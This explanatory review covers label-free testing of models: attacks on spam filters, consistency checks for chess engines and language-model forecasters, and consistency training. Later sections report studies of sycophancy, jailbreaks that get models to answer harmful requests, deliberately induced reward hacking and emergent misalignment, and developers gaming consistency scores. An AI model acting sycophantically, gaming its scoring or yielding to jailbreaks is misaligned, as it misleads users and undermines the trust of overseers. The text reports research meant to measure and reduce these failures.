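ROCKET had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, and BERT-Attack beat it on several others. But BERT-Attack often destroyed the message, so many of its successes would be useless to an attacker. On the two spam datasets, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time, because the filter was more than 99% accurate. A spammer with more labels might not have done much better.

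The experiment shows that crude edits can work, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers use them. Chen and colleagues took their rules from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, competition reports and their own intuition. They also cite Yuan and colleagues (2019), who found that people promoting illicit products online used simple tricks instead of the elaborate attacks developed for image classifiers.

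Even ROCKET uses labels in one step, to choose the distracting words. Chen and colleagues looked for words that are more common in texts with the label the attacker wants, such as legitimate emails. A spammer could find legitimate emails in their own inbox without paying anyone to label them.

The objection may also have weakened since 2022. Part of it was that swapping words or paraphrasing takes expertise and special software, but now anyone can ask a language model to reword a message.

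## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

A tester can pay people to label film reviews, but some labels can't be bought. Nobody can yet say who will win an election in 2028. When a chess program plays better than any human, no human player can reliably score the positions used to test it. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have offended again on bail.

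Until the right answer to a question is known, a tester can't use it in an attack that needs labels, but can use it in a label-free attack if they know how the right answers to related questions must fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built such tests for chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

### Four rules for a chess program

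Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. Leela scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Anyone can see whether Leela wins its games, but people can't check its score for a single position. They can check four rules:

1. **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change who is winning.
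2. **Recommended move.** Leela's score assumes the best play, so making the move it recommends shouldn't change who is winning either.
3. **Board symmetry.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should leave the score the same.
4. **Mirrored players.** If White and Black swap positions, the scores should swap with them.

After a move, it is the other player's turn, so a score of 0.3 should become −0.3. The tests account for this change of sign.

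For three of the rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. For the symmetry rule, they randomly generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in those games. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than each listed amount.

| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
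|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored players | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The first column isn't an error rate, because some differences are legitimate. Under the recommended-move rule, for example, scores can drift a little as the game goes on and the result becomes less uncertain. Large gaps are harder to explain this way. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela gave Black a 0% chance, because the move let White go for checkmate.

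More computing reduces these failures slowly. In the tests above, Leela could examine 400 possible future positions, called nodes, per search. With 3,200 nodes, eight times as many, violations of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. That is a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling of the search.

### Random and adversarial search

Large gaps are rare, so most randomly sampled boards don't show one. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm on the symmetry rule. It starts with 1,000 random boards and scores each by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the board and of the same board turned by 180 degrees. It keeps the boards with large gaps, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting over. The search needs only Leela's evaluations, not labels or access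 to the network's internals.

They gave both methods 50,000 positions and let Leela examine 1,600 nodes per search. The last column covers three runs of the genetic search.

| Gap between the two scores | Random search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

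Fluri and colleagues report that the genetic search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. That ratio is for gaps above 0.75 in the first run, and it is approximate because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The genetic search found fewer small gaps than random sampling did. It is better at finding severe failures, but its rates don't measure how often Leela fails on ordinary positions.

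Programs that play about equally well can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman program. One evaluated positions with a neural network and the other with hand-written rules, and the researchers adjusted the amount of search so that each played about as well as Leela. Under the recommended-move rule, the neural-network version had gaps above 0.5 in 1.1% of positions and the hand-written version in 0.2%. The hand-written version needed far more search to reach that strength, and when the researchers cut its search to match the other version's, it was no longer more consistent.

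### Forecasts and legal decisions

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old. The last two columns show how often each model's answers produced a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What must hold | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
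| Paraphrase | Four wordings of a question get the same probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of the 100-metre record never get slower in later years | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex rules such as Bayes' rule could keep exposing failures as models improve. The table is weak evidence for this, because the rules are scored on different scales. A strong violation of the negation rule means that the two probabilities add up to a number more than 0.2 away from 1. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference slightly over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

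Randomness explains only part of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, they found strong violations in about 6% of cases, compared with 30.8% for paraphrases.

In the first legal experiment, a version of BERT read the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether each involved a human rights violation. The court's rulings provide labels, but people may disagree about whether a ruling was right. Rewording one fact at random rarely changed the prediction. As in the chess experiment, a guided search found more failures. When the researchers reworded the fact that had the most weight in the model's internal calculations, 50% of the "no violation" predictions flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions did.

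In the second legal experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail. For each of 1,560 real suspects, they created five versions with a milder criminal record and five with a worse one. Whatever the right decision is, a worse record shouldn't help the suspect. The model's answer moved in the wrong direction for 78 suspects (5%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only ten of these cases. The others involved an undecided answer.

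Earlier studies with these data asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues avoided that question because an extra past crime could conceivably lower the true risk, which would make the rule false.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A tester can measure a forecasting model's consistency immediately but can't measure its accuracy until the outcomes are known. Testing the model on past events avoids the wait, but its training data may include the outcomes. Consistency would therefore be more useful if it predicted accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests whether it does, using ten rules of probability.

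They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use a version of this idea in which prices respond to the trader's bets. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

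−2 · log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it is about 0.010. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the total is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. The same gap counts as more serious near certainty, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more.

They compared these profits with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between profit and Brier score across models for some of the rules. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

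| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The choice of rule matters, and negation is a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. The experiment also covered only a few models, and better models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for the combined rules. With a second measure of violations, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

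Newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The researchers divided a stock's possible returns on the next trading day into four ranges and asked each model about all 14 combinations of them, each in a separate session.

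In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two together, though the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each separate bet and sell a third of a unit of the combined one. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models very similarly (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have learned about these returns in training, which would improve both accuracy and consistency and could therefore inflate the correlation.

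Consistency also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed reliably in consistency and 32 in accuracy. Consistency is therefore a sensitive measure, but the extra differences it detects may be unrelated to accuracy.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results. Most of the models it covers did very well on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Both checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event. A model can keep its answers consistent more easily if it sees those outcomes together than if it sees them in separate sessions.

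### Which answer is wrong?

Since a violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, correcting it takes some guesswork. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first. The tester could lower the second forecast, raise the first, or set both to 45%.

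Suppose the true probabilities are 40% and 30%. Setting both forecasts to 45% makes the first less accurate and the second more accurate, and the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.04 to 0.025. The smallest possible correction can never increase this sum, because the true probabilities satisfy the rule, but it can make the one forecast that somebody needs less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of correcting the probabilities given by GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions. Before any correction, its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. Changing the probabilities just enough to remove all contradictions improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own numbers also removed the contradictions, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

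Training another model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, as well as the number, improved accuracy by much more, 9.3%. A version trained without any penalty for inconsistency was just as accurate, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the extra evidence in the reasoning.

Improving accuracy may do more for consistency than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained models on the outcomes of past events. The models' forecasts also became more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

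### Consistent but mistaken

Hedging can hide mistakes here too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase rules. It passes seven of their ten rules. It fails the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, while its forecast for both events happening is 50%.

Paleka and colleagues expect that satisfying many different rules at once is harder without a coherent picture of the world.

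For probabilities, a tester can check every rule at once. Andrews builds on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. It states that a set of forecasts gives a bettor no way to guarantee a profit if, and only if, some complete assignment of probabilities could have produced all of them. A computer can search directly for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If no bets guarantee a profit, no other rule of probability can expose a contradiction in the same answers.

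A model can still be tested with new questions when nobody knows the right answer. Andrews and Sarkar first asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately, then added questions about both together. The added questions raised the guaranteed profit from betting against the model's answers by 0.0024 per unit staked, which is more than the total guaranteed profit in their basic test of the same model.

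But the beliefs behind the answers can be coherent and still false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, however many questions the tester asks. Only evidence from outside the forecasts, such as yesterday's stock prices, would expose the mistake.

### Training or prompting a model to look consistent

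If developers use a consistency score as a target, they may improve the score without improving the forecasts. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%.

Paleka and colleagues got a similar result with a program that generates related questions and adjusts the forecasts until they agree. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent under other rules.

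One defence is to keep some rules secret from the developers, or to pick rules at random from a long list for each question. Another is to ask related questions in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into a single request, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. In separate sessions, even an irrelevant remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts less consistent.

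Paleka and colleagues also suggest using a second AI system to write questions meant to draw inconsistent answers from the forecaster. Like the genetic search on Leela, this would concentrate testing where failures are most likely. They have published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, so testers can measure a model's consistency now and compare it with the model's accuracy once the answers are known.

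## Can failures found without labels be used to train more robust models?

Failures found without labels can be used to train more robust models, but they show only that a model's answers are inconsistent. Training on them can make the answers consistent without making them correct, so the training also needs something to guide the model towards correct answers. This can be a set of labels or a model that already performs well on ordinary inputs.

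### The training objective

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it is learning and train it to answer the attacked inputs correctly. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, split this task into two parts:

total loss = labelled loss + λ · stability penalty

The labelled loss is the ordinary training loss. The stability penalty measures how far an attack can move the model's output on unlabelled inputs, and λ sets its weight. In a film-review classifier, the labelled loss trains the classifier to label "Highly watchable stuff" as positive, while the penalty trains it to give the same answer after a small change to any review, labelled or not.

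Only the labelled loss needs ground-truth labels, but training still needs that loss because a classifier could otherwise reduce the penalty to zero by giving every review the same score.

The split works because a model's error rate under attack can't exceed its ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs on which the attack changes its prediction. Uesato and colleagues cite a network that classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 46% of attacked ones. Ordinary mistakes account for 13 points of the 54% error under attack, and changed predictions, which unlabelled images can help reduce, account for the other 41.

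### Unsupervised adversarial training on images

Uesato and colleagues tested three versions of the penalty, which they call unsupervised adversarial training. The online-target version compares the model's current output on an image with its output on the attacked image. Miyato and colleagues had already used this penalty in virtual adversarial training, but with a one-step attack, while Uesato and colleagues used many steps.

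The fixed-target version first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. That classifier's predictions on the unlabelled images, called pseudo-labels, then serve as the labels in standard adversarial training. The third version, UAT++, combines the other two and worked best.

A simple mathematical model suggests that robust training might need few labels. The model has two clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that one labelled point is enough to classify new points with 1% error, but that keeping the error this low under attack takes a number of labelled points that grows roughly with √d. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled point is enough even under attack if the learner also has a number of unlabelled points proportional to √d. The learner uses the labelled point to build a rough classifier, labels the other points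 with it, and averages them to locate the clouds precisely.

The proof assumes the clouds are far enough apart for the rough classifier to be nearly always right. Film reviews may not separate so neatly by sentiment, and VDBA's clusters had the same problem.

Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels from CIFAR-10 and added up to 32,000 unlabelled images. They kept 1,000 labels from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and added up to 60,000 unlabelled images. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack.

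| Training data | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus unlabelled images (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

They report a gain of 21.7 points on CIFAR-10 and say that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones would have. From the accuracies in the table, that share is 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for house numbers. The figure of over 95% seems to come from dividing one accuracy by the other instead of comparing the gains, but by either calculation, training without the labels lost little of the improvement.

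Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the network did 6.3 points better under attack than networks trained only on labelled images. Ordinary accuracy is more sensitive to these errors. In training without attacks, each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels lowered it by about 0.78 points. A network trained on pseudo-labels can therefore become more stable while also learning the first classifier's mistakes.

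The unlabelled CIFAR-10 images still depended on human work, because people had selected them to fit the ten classes. Uesato and colleagues therefore also used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered automatically through web searches. They kept images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class, then used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to pick the 20,000 images that best fit each class. Adding these 200,000 images to the full labelled set raised the best accuracy under a strong attack from 52.58% to 56.30%.

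Much of that gain may come from a deeper network. In a network as deep as the previous best model, the extra images raised accuracy by only 0.77 points, to 53.35%. With 500,000 extra images, accuracy fell to 48.99%, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to a larger share of irrelevant images.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' network correctly classified 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with the same limit on pixel changes, though under a different set of attacks. Some of the images it got wrong no longer clearly showed their original class, so better training can't eliminate all of these errors.

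Image encoders can be trained against attacks without labels, because their ordinary training doesn't use any. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained the encoder MOCOv2 on their own label-free attacks, the success rate of the cat-and-dog impersonation attack halved. Certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers that come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, tripled. They needed labels only for the small classifier they used to check the results.

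### Text classifiers with few labels

On text, virtual adversarial training was meant to improve ordinary accuracy, not to stop attackers. Miyato and colleagues compared error rates with and without the penalty:

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 7.39% | 5.91% |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.54% |
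| Reuters news topics | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 9,596 | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The networks trained without the penalty had also learned from unlabelled text beforehand, so the improvement came from the penalty. Random changes to the embeddings helped less than attacks did, lowering the IMDB error only to 6.78%.

The penalty made the Rotten Tomatoes classifier worse. Its labelled reviews were few and short, and Miyato and colleagues added nearly 8 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspect that the penalty overwhelmed the labelled loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Adding an attack that used the true labels reduced the error to 16.6%.

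On IMDB, the training also moved "bad" from third-nearest neighbour of "good" among the word embeddings to 21st. To fit the labels, the network has to let the two words shift its answer in opposite directions, but the penalty grows when the answer changes a lot over a short distance. The network can fit the labels and keep the penalty low by moving the words apart.

None of these datasets has very few labels. *USB* (2022), a benchmark for learning mostly from unlabelled data, includes harder cases. *Imprecise Label Learning* (2023) gives these error rates for virtual adversarial training on it:

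| Task | Classes | Error with fewer labels | Error with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 25.93% (20 labels) | 11.61% (100 labels) |
| AG News topics | 4 | 14.70% (40 labels) | 11.71% (200 labels) |
| Yahoo question topics | 10 | 34.87% (500 labels) | 31.50% (2,000 labels) |
| Yelp star ratings | 5 | 52.97% (250 labels) | 45.30% (1,000 labels) |

The benchmark also sets aside 1,000 labelled reviews per class for validation, which researchers normally use to choose their settings. For IMDB, that is 100 times the 20 labelled training reviews. The error rates don't show how much the penalty contributed, because a network that has already learned from a lot of text may do well with 100 labels even without it.

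### Consistency training of language models

Later methods change the text instead of the embeddings. Qizhe Xie and colleagues (2020) trained models to give matching predictions for an unlabelled example and an altered copy, such as a paraphrase. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to large language models.

They address two problems. A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong, and a jailbreak is added text that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model often responds well to the plain prompt, so its own response can serve as the training target:

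1. Give the model a plain prompt and record its response.
2. Add misleading text to the prompt, such as a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

This is called bias-augmented consistency training. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which compares the network's internal values on the two prompts instead of its responses to them.

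Nobody has to write the correct response, but the process still uses some human judgement. The sycophancy training required the user's suggestion to be wrong, so someone had to know the right answer. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues started from requests already known to be harmful and kept only those the model refused when asked plainly.

Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in several Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering the models' scores on general-knowledge questions. Training on responses worked much better against jailbreaks. On one test, it cut their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

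As a side effect, the model refused more harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 76% of harmless test requests after training on responses, compared with 88% after training on internal values. These requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the loss in everyday use is probably smaller. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training would help.

### Consistent errors after training

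Training for agreement doesn't correct a consistent error, because the two answers already match. The earlier classifier flips on 12 of 100 reviews and gives the same wrong answer twice on another 5, so 11% of its answers are wrong. Suppose that training removes every flip and leaves its answers on the other reviews unchanged. The error rate falls to 5% if all 12 pairs end up with the right answer, but rises to 17% if they all end up with the wrong one. Both resulting classifiers would get a perfect score on a consistency test.

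Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how often training makes bad behaviour worse. They deliberately gave seven open models one of four flaws, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Besides sycophancy, the flaws were:

- reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in how its work is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour in general
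- spurious correlations, in which a model relies on misleading patterns in its training data

The table shows how often each flaw became less common across all the methods, and the average change for the two that Irpan and colleagues tested.

| Flaw | Runs in which it fell | Training on internal values | Training on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
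| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs, although their counts for the four flaws add up to 682.

The sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because Africa and Mani's models started out sycophantic, so the responses used as targets were often sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues' models usually responded well to plain prompts.

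Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses variable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. They compared the training responses from a smaller and a larger model. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward-hacking responses differed about ten times as much. This difference is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

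Some methods sample several responses and train on the one with the highest score, which could also affect the results. If 30% of a model's responses are bad and bad ones always score highest, choosing the best of three raises the share of bad responses to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice, the scores were only weakly related to bad behaviour, so this can't explain most of the changes. But sycophancy didn't rise when Africa and Mani trained models on a single response to each prompt, so selection may still contribute to that flaw.

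The risk also seems much smaller for models that have had ordinary safety training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models that had only learned to predict text, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in versions also trained to follow instructions. All the flaws were artificial, though, so the results don't show how often consistency training would entrench a flaw that arose naturally.

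### Learning to ignore changes that matter

A model can also become so stable that it ignores changes that should affect its answer. Tramèr and colleagues found this with handwritten digits, and Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured it on text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked them with two kinds of word swap. A synonym attack succeeds if the answer changes when it shouldn't. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same.

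| Training of RoBERTa | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% | 87.7% |
| Adversarial training (A2T) | 19.8% | 56.8% | 87.0% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.0% | 67.2% | 86.2% |
| Balanced training | 27.3% | 38.7% | 87.2% |

SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate by two-thirds but raised the antonym attack's by about 11 points. A2T reduced synonym failures less and hardly affected antonym failures, so the size of the side effect depends on the method. As in Morris's tests, some antonym swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. These models were also trained on labelled text, which means labels alone don't prevent the problem.

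Balanced training, Chen and colleagues' remedy, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls the original x towards its synonym version, x_syn. The second pushes the antonym version, x_ant, away until it is at least m from the original. α and β weight the two terms. Neither term contains a ground-truth label, but Chen and colleagues used labels to choose sentence pairs for which an antonym would probably change the answer. The model became much better at detecting antonyms, but it lost most of SAFER's resistance to synonym swaps.

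The evidence on large language models is more limited. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much of a prompt, and their tests weren't designed to detect every way this could happen. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a more serious side effect when they trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers. The model showed much less frustration, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused. Scores on general ability tests barely changed, so those tests alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.
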